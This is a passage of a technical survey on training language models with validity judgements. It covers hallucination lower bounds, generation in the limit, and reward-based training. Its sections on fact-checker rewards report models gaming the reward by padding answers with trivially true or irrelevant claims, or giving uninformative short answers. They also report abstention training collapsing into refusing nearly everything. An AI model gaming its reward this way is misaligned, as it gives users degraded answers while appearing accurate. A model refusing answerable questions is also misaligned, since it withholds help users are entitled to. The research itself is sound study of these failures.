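| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 (2018) | Q contains a fully valid model | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| ERM with the log-loss | p lies in Q | 7,000 | 0 |
| Learned rule | D = 70, γ = 0.5 | 32,000 | 74,000 |

The guarantees differ slightly because, for ERM, ε1 limits the distance from p rather than the excess loss. At ten seconds per judgement, one person would need about five weeks to answer 74,000 queries, compared with four years for 2.8 million.

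The learned rule's advantage over Algorithm 1 depends on D and γ. With γ at 0.5, the rule uses more queries than Algorithm 1 once D exceeds about 2,600. With D at 70, it uses more once γ falls below about 0.02.

These counts leave out any queries needed to clean the raw data. If half of the raw examples are invalid, ERM needs about 14,000 queries after all, the learned rule needs about 138,000 in total, and Algorithm 1's total barely changes.

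### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Taken literally, the realizable assumption fails for standard neural language models. These models assign positive probability to every string, including invalid strings, which have probability zero under p, so p is not in the class.

A rich class might still contain a model very close to p, but maximum likelihood may not find it. Rohatgi and colleagues describe problems in which some model is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from p, yet maximum likelihood returns one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the output length. With ε² = 0.0001 and outputs of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that squared distance can be on the order of 0.1. They suggest that language models may face such a mismatch between the class and p when a network of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet, or when a small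 model learns from a larger one.

Real training text also contains errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses a standard inequality to show that a model that closely fits such a corpus must produce some invalid outputs. For example, if 5% of the corpus is invalid and the model's log-loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, at least 2.5% of its outputs must be invalid, and more data from the same corpus would not help.

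The assumption of a simple rule suits some kinds of validity better than others. A linear classifier might detect a common formatting error, and with 69 numerical features its VC dimension is 70. The assumption fits factual truth poorly, because many facts are unrelated. An answer about one person's birthday, for example, provides no information about anyone else's. Given one statement about the birthday of each of a million people, any combination of the statements could be true, so D is at least a million, and the formula gives about a billion queries at γ = 0.5.

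Without queries, maximum likelihood can also fail when the rule for correctness comes from a small class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that knows this class and sees questions with correct answers. Whenever a question has two correct answers, infinitely many models can divide the probability between them, so a small class of rules can correspond to an infinite class of models. A high likelihood then guarantees no more about questions outside the training set than agreeing with the training examples does.

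### The log-loss when p lies outside Q

Rittler and Chaudhuri leave open how many queries a learner needs under the log-loss when p lies outside Q and the complexity of the valid set is not limited. They hope that the properties of the log-loss and the validity of the training samples would keep the number low.

The hidden-item example rules this out for proper learners, because its p lies outside Q and the example also works under the log-loss. The remaining question is whether improper learners can do better than Algorithm 1. This appears to be still open, though several papers have addressed parts of it.

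Rohatgi and colleagues study the log-loss when p is outside Q, but without queries. They aim for a model whose squared Hellinger distance from p is at most C times that of the best model in Q, plus an error that vanishes with more data. A model's invalidity can't exceed this distance, so the same bound applies to invalidity. With maximum likelihood, C must grow at least in proportion to the output length. The ρ-estimator achieves a constant C but is computationally impractical.

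Such a guarantee helps only if some model in Q is already close to p. On the grid, the closest rectangles in Hellinger distance are the top row and the left column, at about 0.55, while the whole grid is at about 1.13. Minimising Hellinger distance thus selects a valid model, whereas minimising the capped log-loss selects a mostly invalid one. But with C = 2, the bound on invalidity would be above 1 and therefore uninformative.

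Results for the realizable case, where p belongs to the class, may also fail to carry over to the case where p may lie outside it. Ben-David et al. (2023) show in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that some classes of distributions are learnable only in the realizable case, although in binary classification learnability in that case implies learnability in the other. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* similarly shows that, without structural assumptions, every algorithm for generating new strings from a distribution's support fails on some distribution, however many examples it sees.

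*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds validity answers to a small problem in which the model class can't represent the target. Outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and third symbols match. The model chooses the third symbol based only on the second. Training rewards valid outputs and penalises distance from a starting model whose outputs are valid about 35% of the time. The share of valid outputs rises to nearly 100%, but the model collapses onto a few outputs.

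A fully valid model in this class must lose some variety. Each middle symbol has to determine the third symbol, and therefore the first, so the model can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. An improper learner that found the matching rule could keep all nine by restricting the starting model to sequences that satisfy the rule.

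## 2023 to 2025: what valid text alone cannot teach, and what yes-or-no answers add

If p lies in Q, a learner with enough valid data needs no queries. For unrelated facts such as birthdays, nearly every fact must appear in the data. Real training text falls short of that, and researchers have calculated how often a model must be wrong as a result. Others have asked whether a generator that sees only valid examples can ever stop making mistakes, and what it gains from validity queries.

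### Facts that occur once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts that no rule can predict. Their example sentence begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A model can learn that people write such sentences, but not which unseen ones are true. The paper assumes ideal training data, in which every document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the documents are drawn independently from the same distribution.

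The first step is to estimate how many facts the data leave out. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing does this by counting the facts that occur exactly once. Their share of the training examples is close to the probability that the next example will contain a new fact. Suppose a million people are equally likely to appear, and the data contain a million birthday records. Then about 37% of the people never appear, and about 37% of the records are for people who appear only once.

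For n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in the paper's sense if the pieces of information it generates with probability z occur, on average, in a fraction z of natural text. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

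For the lunch sentences, false versions vastly outnumber true ones, so the third term is negligible. If half of these facts occurred only once in the data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Titles of published articles usually occur many times, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent fake titles, although models do.

This version of the bound is useless for birthdays. Each true date has 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 37% of records that occur once.

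### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues obtained a sharper bound in 2025 by treating a generative model as a classifier. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are real examples from p, and the other half are invalid outputs chosen uniformly at random. A model q takes the test by labelling an output x valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of invalid outputs. For every model q, and every p that gives probability only to valid outputs,

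Inv(q) ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms are as follows:

- Inv(q) is the model's invalidity, which the paper writes as err.
- err_iiv is the fraction of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid outputs. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of outputs that the model labels valid. It measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

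The proof splits the model's mistakes into two kinds. The first kind is an invalid output in A, which the test presents with probability 1/(2|E|) and the model generates with probability above 1/|E|. These outputs therefore add at least twice as much to Inv(q) as to err_iiv.

The second kind is a valid output outside A. The test presents each such output with half its probability under p, so twice their contribution to err_iiv equals p's total probability outside A. The model's total probability outside A differs from this by at most δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there is on valid outputs, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is on invalid outputs, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

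The 10 by 10 grid, with 19 valid and 81 invalid cells, provides a check on the bound. The whole-grid model gives each cell a probability of 1/100, which is below 1/81, so it labels every cell invalid. It is wrong on all the real examples, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is 0 because A is empty. The bound is therefore 1 − 19/81, or about 0.77, and the model's actual invalidity is 0.81.

The top-row model gives each of its ten cells a probability of 1/10 and labels them valid. It misses the other nine valid cells, so 2 · err_iiv is 9/19, or about 0.47. But δ is also about 0.47, since all of the model's outputs lie in the top row and only 10/19 of the real data do. The two terms cancel, so the bound is consistent with the model's invalidity of 0.

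### Why ordinary training keeps δ small

Maximum likelihood minimises the uncapped log-loss. Suppose we multiply the probability of every output in A by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at the rate q(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 70% but only 60% of real examples are in A, making the outputs in A slightly less likely reduces the loss.

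A model class that can make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ. Large neural networks can probably make it, at least approximately, though rectangles can't. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on such questions is not the same as calibration over everything the model generates.

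Anyone who can compute q(x) can estimate δ without an oracle by comparing the share of real examples above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

### The birthday example

For models that answer questions, the 2025 paper replaces the ratio |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 invalid ones, so the ratio is 2/364.

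If a person is absent from the training data but the true distribution always gives their birthday, the model cannot tell which date is right, so err_iiv is 1/2 on average. The bound is then 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% minus δ. A model that guesses uniformly among the 365 dates has δ = 0 and is wrong 99.7% of the time.

For the whole set of questions, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr. This is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". With N training examples, any learner's model satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

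Inv(q) ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 · log N)/√N − δ.

If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, a calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of its answers wrong. With only a million examples, the correction for N grows to 12 percentage points and the bound falls to 7.7%. The paper also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to the 18.0% bound. It memorises every date in the data and guesses uniformly for everyone else, and at N = 100 million it gets at most about 20.1% of its answers wrong.

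This is compatible with the zero-query result for the realizable case. If Q contains every way of assigning birthdays to a million people, log|Q| is about 5.9 million. With ε2 = 0.01, the earlier formula gives a sample size of about 590 million. If everyone is equally likely to appear, each person appears about 590 times, and the singleton rate is practically zero.

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid test because its class is too simple. Suppose each question has exactly one valid answer and at least C possible answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that the invalidity is then at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest test error that any model in the class can reach with any threshold. This bound has no δ term. For the trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and the lowest test error is 1/2, so the bound equals the error rate of 1/2 found earlier.

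### Whether a validity oracle escapes the bound

The inequality for Inv(q) holds for every model, including one that a learner found using queries. Queries can help either by lowering err_iiv or by leading the learner to a valid model with a larger δ.

Queries can lower err_iiv because they supply information that the valid text lacks. The proof of the singleton bound requires the learner's model to be independent of the birthdays of people absent from the data. A query about one of those birthdays breaks that independence.

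Learning facts this way is slow. Suppose, in an example from neither paper, that a learner can find an unseen birthday only by asking whether a particular date is right. If all 365 dates are equally likely, it needs about 183 queries on average for one person and about 183 million for a million people.

A learner can learn to abstain without finding the date. Suppose the model guesses when asked about someone absent from the data. The learner queries 300 of these guesses, and on average fewer than one is right. It can then replace every answer about an absent person with "I don't know" and check 300 outputs of the new model. This takes the same number of queries for a thousand absent people as for a million, provided the learner can recognise them, for instance by searching the data for their names. Algorithm 1's fallback output similarly replaces doubtful answers with a safe one.

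The theorem permits this because of its δ term. For an absent person, the new model always answers "I don't know", while the true distribution always gives a date. The set A contains only "I don't know", so q(A) = 1, p(A) = 0 and δ = 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. If 20% of the questions are about absent people and the model answers all the others correctly, δ is 0.2 overall.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no errors but isn't calibrated.

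Training that minimises log-loss favours guessing over abstaining. With the loss capped at M = 10, a uniform guess gives a loss of log 365, or 5.9, for each person absent from the training data, while "I don't know" gives a loss of 10.

The 2018 guarantee also limits how often a learner can abstain. If Q contains a valid model that knows every birthday, the learner's loss must be within ε1 of that model's. With ε1 = 0.5 and M = 10, the learner can abstain on at most 5% of the questions and must know the birthdays for the rest. For a million people and ε2 = 0.01, Algorithm 1's formula gives about 236 billion queries, over a thousand times as many as trying dates one at a time.

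All this assumes that the oracle accepts "I don't know" as valid, and many graders of language models do not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Under such a rule, a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer (nine points at t = 0.9), so that answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above t.

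### Generation in the limit

The bounds so far apply to a fixed amount of data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask what a generator can achieve if the examples never run out. They make no assumptions about probabilities. The setting is a game, in which a language is simply an infinite set of strings:

1. An adversary secretly picks a target language K from a known list L1, L2, L3 and so on. The list may be infinite.
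2. The adversary shows the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears.
3. After each example, the generator outputs a string. It receives no feedback.

The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it outputs is in K and is not among the examples shown so far. It can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but this is not a validity query, because the generator isn't told which of those languages is K.

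In an older version of the game, the learner had to name K, a task called identification. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible even for some simple lists, and Dana Angluin later characterised the lists for which it is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list, meaning every list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

At step t, their algorithm keeps those of the first t languages that contain all the examples so far. A kept language is critical if every kept language with a lower number contains it, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language. Any language before K that lacks part of K drops out when the adversary shows a string from the missing part. After that, all the kept languages before K contain K, so K is critical. The last critical language is then either K or a later language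 that lies inside K, so the algorithm's outputs are valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of candidate languages, a fixed number of different examples is enough to generate new valid strings, whichever language is the target. Suppose one language contains all strings and the other only those of even length. No fixed number of examples is enough to identify the target, because an adversary choosing examples from the first language can show any number of even-length strings before an odd-length one. But a generator can output unseen even-length strings from the start, because they are valid in both languages.

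### The conflict between validity and breadth

The algorithm may eventually generate from only a small part of K, because the critical languages after K can be much smaller than K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every valid generator must sacrifice breadth in this way.

A list of sets of integers shows the problem. One language contains all integers, and for each integer i, another contains every integer from i upwards. Valid generation is easy because the generator can always output a number larger than any it has seen. Suppose a generator could also eventually produce exactly the unseen members of K, whichever language K is. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. These fit the language that starts at 0, so at some point the generator must cover exactly the unseen integers from 0 upwards. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the generator covers exactly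 the unseen integers from −1 upwards. It then shows −2, and so on.

In the end, the adversary shows every integer, so K is the language of all integers, but the generator has missed part of K infinitely many times. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same kind of staged listing to explain why identification fails.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the conflict is general. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution whose support is K. For any list that does not allow identification, no generator in a large class can achieve both validity and full breadth, however many examples it receives. The class consists of generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. It includes any model that writes one token at a time using finite computation per token. Without the breadth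 requirement, the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

Later work showed that the restriction to this class was unnecessary. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a list on which every generator fails. They and Kalavasis and colleagues then extended the result to all lists that violate a version of Angluin's condition. Charikar and Pabbaraju's requirement is also weaker than exact breadth, because it allows a generator to produce finitely many invalid strings as long as its outputs and the examples together cover K.

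These theorems concern only which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. A standard neural language model gives every string some probability, so it has full breadth but counts as invalid, even if only one in a billion of its outputs is invalid. That model would pass the 2018 task at any reasonable ε2 if its loss were low enough. The theorems therefore establish a conflict between perfect validity and full breadth, but they don't show that a model with 1% invalid outputs must lack variety.

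### What negative examples change

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list if it receives both valid and invalid strings, labelled as such. Their result builds on Gold's work. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before K eventually conflicts with a label, because it either lacks a valid string or contains an invalid one. Only finitely many languages come before K, so the guess eventually settles on K or an identical copy, and the learner can then generate from all of K.

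Valid examples alone can't rule out a language that is too large. In the integer example, the language of all integers fits every set of valid examples. If K starts at −1,000, a single label marking −1,001 as invalid excludes the language of all integers.

A learner with a validity oracle can label each possible string as valid or invalid by querying them in turn. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that with one query per step a learner can identify the target in any countable list. The number of steps can depend on the target but not on the order in which the adversary shows the examples.

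### How much validity queries help

Generation in the limit is possible without queries for every countable list of languages, so Charikar and Pabbaraju ask when queries help with uniform generation. Uniform generation requires a generator to succeed after a number of different examples that is the same for every target language and every order of examples.

One of their examples divides the positive integers into larger and larger blocks: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each language consists of one block plus either all negative even integers or all negative odd integers. If the adversary shows 4, 5 and 6, the generator can't tell whether the negative even or negative odd integers are valid, so no unseen number is guaranteed to be valid. By choosing a larger block, the adversary can prolong this uncertainty beyond any fixed number of examples. One validity query about −2 tells the generator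 which negative integers are valid, giving it infinitely many safe outputs.

Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that, in general, uniform generation with one query per step is possible exactly when the GF dimension (for "generation with feedback") is finite. This dimension is the largest d for which the adversary, whatever the generator queries, can always show at least d different examples and reach a position where no unseen string belongs to every language that fits both the examples and the answers. The adversary can then make any new output wrong by choosing a fitting language that lacks it. In the block example, a query about −2 in the first step prevents the adversary from ever reaching such a position, so the dimension is 0.

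Queries do not always help. In another example, each language contains all integers except one or two. The adversary can make most queries useless by showing the queried integer as its next example. If the adversary answers "no", the generator has found one missing integer, but a second could be anywhere. The GF dimension is infinite, so uniform generation is impossible even with queries.

The 2018 task avoids this difficulty because it allows a small amount of invalidity. A model that picks at random from a million unseen integers has an invalidity of at most two in a million, even if it makes no queries.

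Bai and colleagues compare limited and unlimited queries when the generator only has to succeed eventually. They prove that a generator with a fixed maximum number of queries can do no more than one without any. In the proof, the generator without queries simulates the oracle. At each step, it reruns the query algorithm from the beginning, answering "yes" to a query if the string is among the examples so far and "no" otherwise. A wrong "no" becomes "yes" when the string appears. With a fixed maximum number of queries, the answers can change only finitely many times, so they are eventually all correct.

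In the block example, a generator that only has to succeed eventually can wait for the first negative number instead of querying −2. Charikar and Pabbaraju's single query helps only because uniform generation limits how long the generator can wait.

Unlimited queries add power, but only for uncountable collections. Bai and colleagues consider the collection of all sets of integers that contain either every negative integer or every integer above some point. Without queries, every generator fails on some target, because the adversary can gradually show all the negative integers while repeatedly excluding from the target positive integers that the generator has output.

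With queries, their general method gives the following strategy. The generator outputs unseen negative integers in the order −1, −2, −3 and so on, and queries each one. If the answer is always "yes", all its outputs are valid. If the answer is ever "no", the target must contain every integer above some point, so the generator switches to larger and larger positive integers.

All these results concern eventual success, and none gives a polynomial bound on the number of queries. In the last example, if the first missing negative integer is −1,000,000,000, the generator may make up to a billion queries before it switches. Uniform generation fixes the number of examples for each collection, but that number can be arbitrarily large. The exponential rates that Kalavasis and colleagues prove contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so a learner can't use them to decide when it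 has seen enough examples. The results also place no limit on computing time, though later work on time-bounded generation does.

### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) study whether an algorithm can detect that an existing model hallucinates (*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). The detector sees examples from K, has access to the model, and must eventually decide correctly whether the model produces anything outside K. They prove that if the detector sees only valid examples, detection is possible exactly when identification is possible.

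Suppose the model in the integer example can generate every integer. It never hallucinates if K contains all integers, but it does if K starts at −1,000,000. Any finite set of examples from the second language also fits the first, so the detector can never determine which language is K. Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every countable list of languages if the detector receives labelled errors as well as valid examples.

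The detector must catch even extremely rare hallucinations. Someone who can tolerate 1% invalid outputs needs only the earlier 300-query check of a finished model, which doesn't require a list of possible languages.

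## 2018 to 2026: validity judgements in the training of real models

Some experiments with neural networks train a second network to imitate the validity oracle, then use that network to steer the generator. The rest reward the generator directly whenever the oracle accepts one of its outputs.

### A Python interpreter and a chemistry program as oracles

Janz, van der Westhuizen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Generative Model for Validity in Complex Discrete Structures*, took the first approach two months before the preprint of the 2018 paper. One of their oracles was the Python 3 interpreter, which accepts any arithmetic expression that it can evaluate without an error. The interpreter can check only complete expressions, but a generator that writes one character at a time must choose characters that can still lead to a valid expression. Janz and colleagues trained a network to estimate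 whether each possible next character could do so, such that the product of its estimates over a whole expression matched the oracle's answer.

They fixed the length at 25 characters and gave the learner no valid examples, so it learned only from queries. One version queried random expressions. An active version built its queries from the characters whose effect on validity the network predicted with the least certainty. The table shows the results after 800,000 queries. At a lower sampling temperature, the generator chooses the characters the network rates highest more often. The counts are estimated lower bounds on how many different expressions each version can generate.

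| Temperature | Random queries: valid | Random queries: expressions | Active queries: valid | Active queries: expressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 9.7 × 10^27 | 84.1% | 8.2 × 10^28 |
| 0.025 | 96.9% | 2.9 × 10^25 | 99.5% | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| 0.005 | 100.0% | 1.1 × 10^22 | 100.0% | 1.3 × 10^27 |

At the lowest temperature, both versions almost always produce valid outputs, but the estimate for the active one is over 100,000 times as high. Active querying therefore mainly improved breadth. It also added little time, since 10,000 expressions took 37 seconds instead of 31. At that speed, 800,000 take about 50 minutes, whereas a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than a working year.

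In a second experiment, the generator produced molecules as strings of characters, and only 0.5% of its outputs were valid. Janz and colleagues took known molecules, changed about 5% of the characters at random, and used RDKit, a chemistry program, to label the results as valid or invalid. They trained a network on these labels and used it to block characters that it predicted would make a molecule invalid. This raised the share of valid outputs to 22.3%.

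The network was 99.8% accurate on altered molecules it had not seen, but more than three quarters of the generator's outputs were still invalid. One likely reason is that the generator makes different mistakes from those in the training data. Janz and colleagues note that random changes to single characters do not produce errors such as an extra pair of matching brackets. The 2024 method for learning a validity rule avoids this mismatch by querying the fitted model's own outputs.

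### A fact-checker as the oracle

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded the generator directly. They started with two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each answer, a search tool picked out relevant passages from up to ten web pages stored in advance for that prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked the answer for contradictions with those passages. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 if it found even one, however long the answer was.

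"I don't know" also earns 1. In the more usual scheme it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. According to *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, this encourages guessing.

For the first two tests, the table gives the percentage of wrong claims in long answers. For the last two, it gives the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, on which the model could also abstain.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
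| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biography | 76.2 | 45.8 | 81.9 | 46.5 |
| WildHallucination | 47.6 | 29.2 | 50.5 | 28.9 |
| PopQA | 71.2 | 26.8 | 82.2 | 46.6 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 28.3 | 55.1 | 37.3 |

Models from a different company judged three of these tests, and the fourth is multiple choice, so the improvement is unlikely to come from exploiting quirks of the training judge.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. The published percentages imply that, out of 1,000 PopQA questions, the 8B model originally answered about 204 correctly and 712 wrongly and abstained on 84. After training, it answered 180 correctly and 268 wrongly and abstained on 552, which meant 24 fewer correct answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had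 learned when to answer but had not learned more facts.

Long answers became shorter. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The 8B model's average score on ten tests of other abilities also stayed about the same, going from 61.6 to 62.2.

A reward equal to the share of correct claims worked less well. It reduced wrong claims in long answers almost as much, to an average of 40.6% compared with 37.5% for the yes-or-no reward. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the yes-or-no reward. Chen and colleagues found that a model can raise its share of correct claims by adding irrelevant facts or keeping to trivially true statements. Under the yes-or-no reward, adding true statements to an answer that contains an error does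 not increase the reward.

### What such training aims at

Chen and colleagues, like many others, subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. For a single prompt, let q0 be the starting model's distribution over answers and r(x) the reward for answer x. Training looks for the distribution q that maximises

E_{x∼q}[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖q0),

where KL(q‖q0) is the average of log(q(x)/q0(x)) over outputs drawn from q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

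q_β(x) = q0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β · log(q_β(x)/q0(x)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(x) turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(q‖q_β).

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_β, so q_β is the unique optimum.

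With a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, the optimum multiplies the odds of a valid output by e^(1/β). Suppose 20% of the starting model's outputs are invalid and β is 0.2. Then e^(1/β) is e^5, or about 148, and the new invalidity is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 · 148) ≈ 0.0017,

or 0.17%. To reach 1% instead, β could be as large as 0.31.

The optimum loses no breadth, because the probability of every valid output rises by the same factor, here about 1.25. As β approaches 0, q_β approaches the distribution produced by filtering the starting model's outputs at deployment, but the trained model no longer needs the oracle. Both results assume that the model class contains q_β. In the earlier problem with sequences of three symbols, the class did not contain it, and the model collapsed onto a few outputs.

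The formula also helps to explain when the model abstains. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 39% of the time, and with "I don't know" 1% of the time. If β is small, the optimum removes nearly all the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions the same, so the model is right about 98% of the time. If the starting model instead abstains 1% of the time and is otherwise always wrong, the optimum almost always abstains. Abstaining earns the same reward as a correct answer, but the penalty for moving away from q0 keeps the model answering the questions it can already answer.

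This treats each question separately, as if the oracle had judged enough answers to every one. The model has to generalise to questions outside the training set. It can learn from other questions to recognise when it is unsure, but it cannot learn unrelated facts from them, such as a new person's birthday.

### Why the optimum predicts neither the cost nor the result

The formula does not include the number of judgements. Suppose only one in a million of the starting model's outputs is valid, and β is 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of a valid output are higher by a factor of e^20, about 485 million, so 99.8% of outputs are valid. But a learner that samples from the starting model needs a million judgements on average to find the first valid output. Until then every output earns a reward of 0, so the learner cannot use the rewards to tell which outputs are better.

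*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence on the starting model in a simplified setting, where the learner must predict the result of a long sequence of computing steps and the oracle checks only the final answer. A starting model that often succeeds on short sequences may almost never succeed on long ones. If it gets each block of ten steps right half the time, independently, it gets all 100 steps of a longer sequence right about once in 1,000 attempts. The paper's algorithm trains on short blocks first and combines the solutions, so the starting model only has to be reasonably good at short blocks.

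Judgements also become less informative as training succeeds. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, they do not change the model. When 1% of answers are invalid, about 92% of groups of eight contain no invalid answer.

Chen and colleagues' results show that training can end far from the optimum. They set β to 0.001 for the 8B model, which makes e^(1/β) a number with more than 400 digits. At the optimum, the judge would reject almost nothing, yet 26.8% of the PopQA answers were still wrong. The figures differ because the test used new questions and another judge, GRPO rescales the rewards, and the team stopped training if any measure of general ability fell by more than 10%. In one comparison, the model trained with β = 0.001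 also gave very short, uninformative answers that still earned reward, and tripling β prevented this.

Training can even move a model away from the best policy. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting points for wrong answers in benchmarks, so that abstaining scores better than guessing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this rule as a training reward in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, with 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that maximised its score would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). Che and colleagues prove that training can instead produce a model that abstains on nearly everything.

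In their analysis, the model answers with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and training adjusts v. The reward's effect on v and the pull back towards the starting model both contain the factor σ(1 − σ), which is about 2,500 times smaller when the model answers one question in 10,000 than when it answers half of them. The pull also grows with the distance between v and its starting value, but much too slowly to compensate. Training therefore does almost nothing to make a model that has stopped answering start again.

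The collapse happens only if answering every question in the set would lose points overall and the decision to answer depends on parameters that all the questions share. Because of these shared parameters, training the model to abstain on hard questions also pushes it to abstain on easy ones.

Che and colleagues built such a mixture, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on it three times, and tested the model on 500 questions it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although the model was still right 94–97% of the time when it had to answer. When they removed the effect of the hard questions' rewards, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7B model, the probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

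GRPO can distort the rule further. If the model abstains in all but one of a group of G answers, rescaling gives the remaining answer a value of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of λ. A penalty of nine points, which should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, then encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

To address this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with a separate reward for accurate confidence. The model abstains only at deployment, when its confidence is below a threshold. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80% with this method, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

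The evidence comes from one family of models and from mixtures designed to cause the collapse. Other researchers report a milder version of the problem or avoid it. *KARL* (2026) attributes a rapid drift towards abstention to fixed rewards that don't depend on what the model knows, and adapts the reward as that knowledge changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* also reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, but Che and colleagues point out that it used a penalty of only one point and that its training data may not have met the conditions for collapse.

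It is not unusual for answering to lose points. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge in many fields that deducts one point per error. At least 33 of the more than 36 leading models tested had negative scores, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models have replaced many of these, and error rates vary widely with question difficulty, so the result is not an estimate of how often today's models are wrong in ordinary use.

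### Judging the learner's own outputs

A fixed set of judgements may omit the outputs that a learner later has to deal with. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove this for learned verifiers, which replace the oracle after training. In their setting, a fixed generator writes a solution step by step. The verifier checks each step, and if it rejects one, the generator tries again. If a set number of attempts at a step all fail, the system replies "I don't know".

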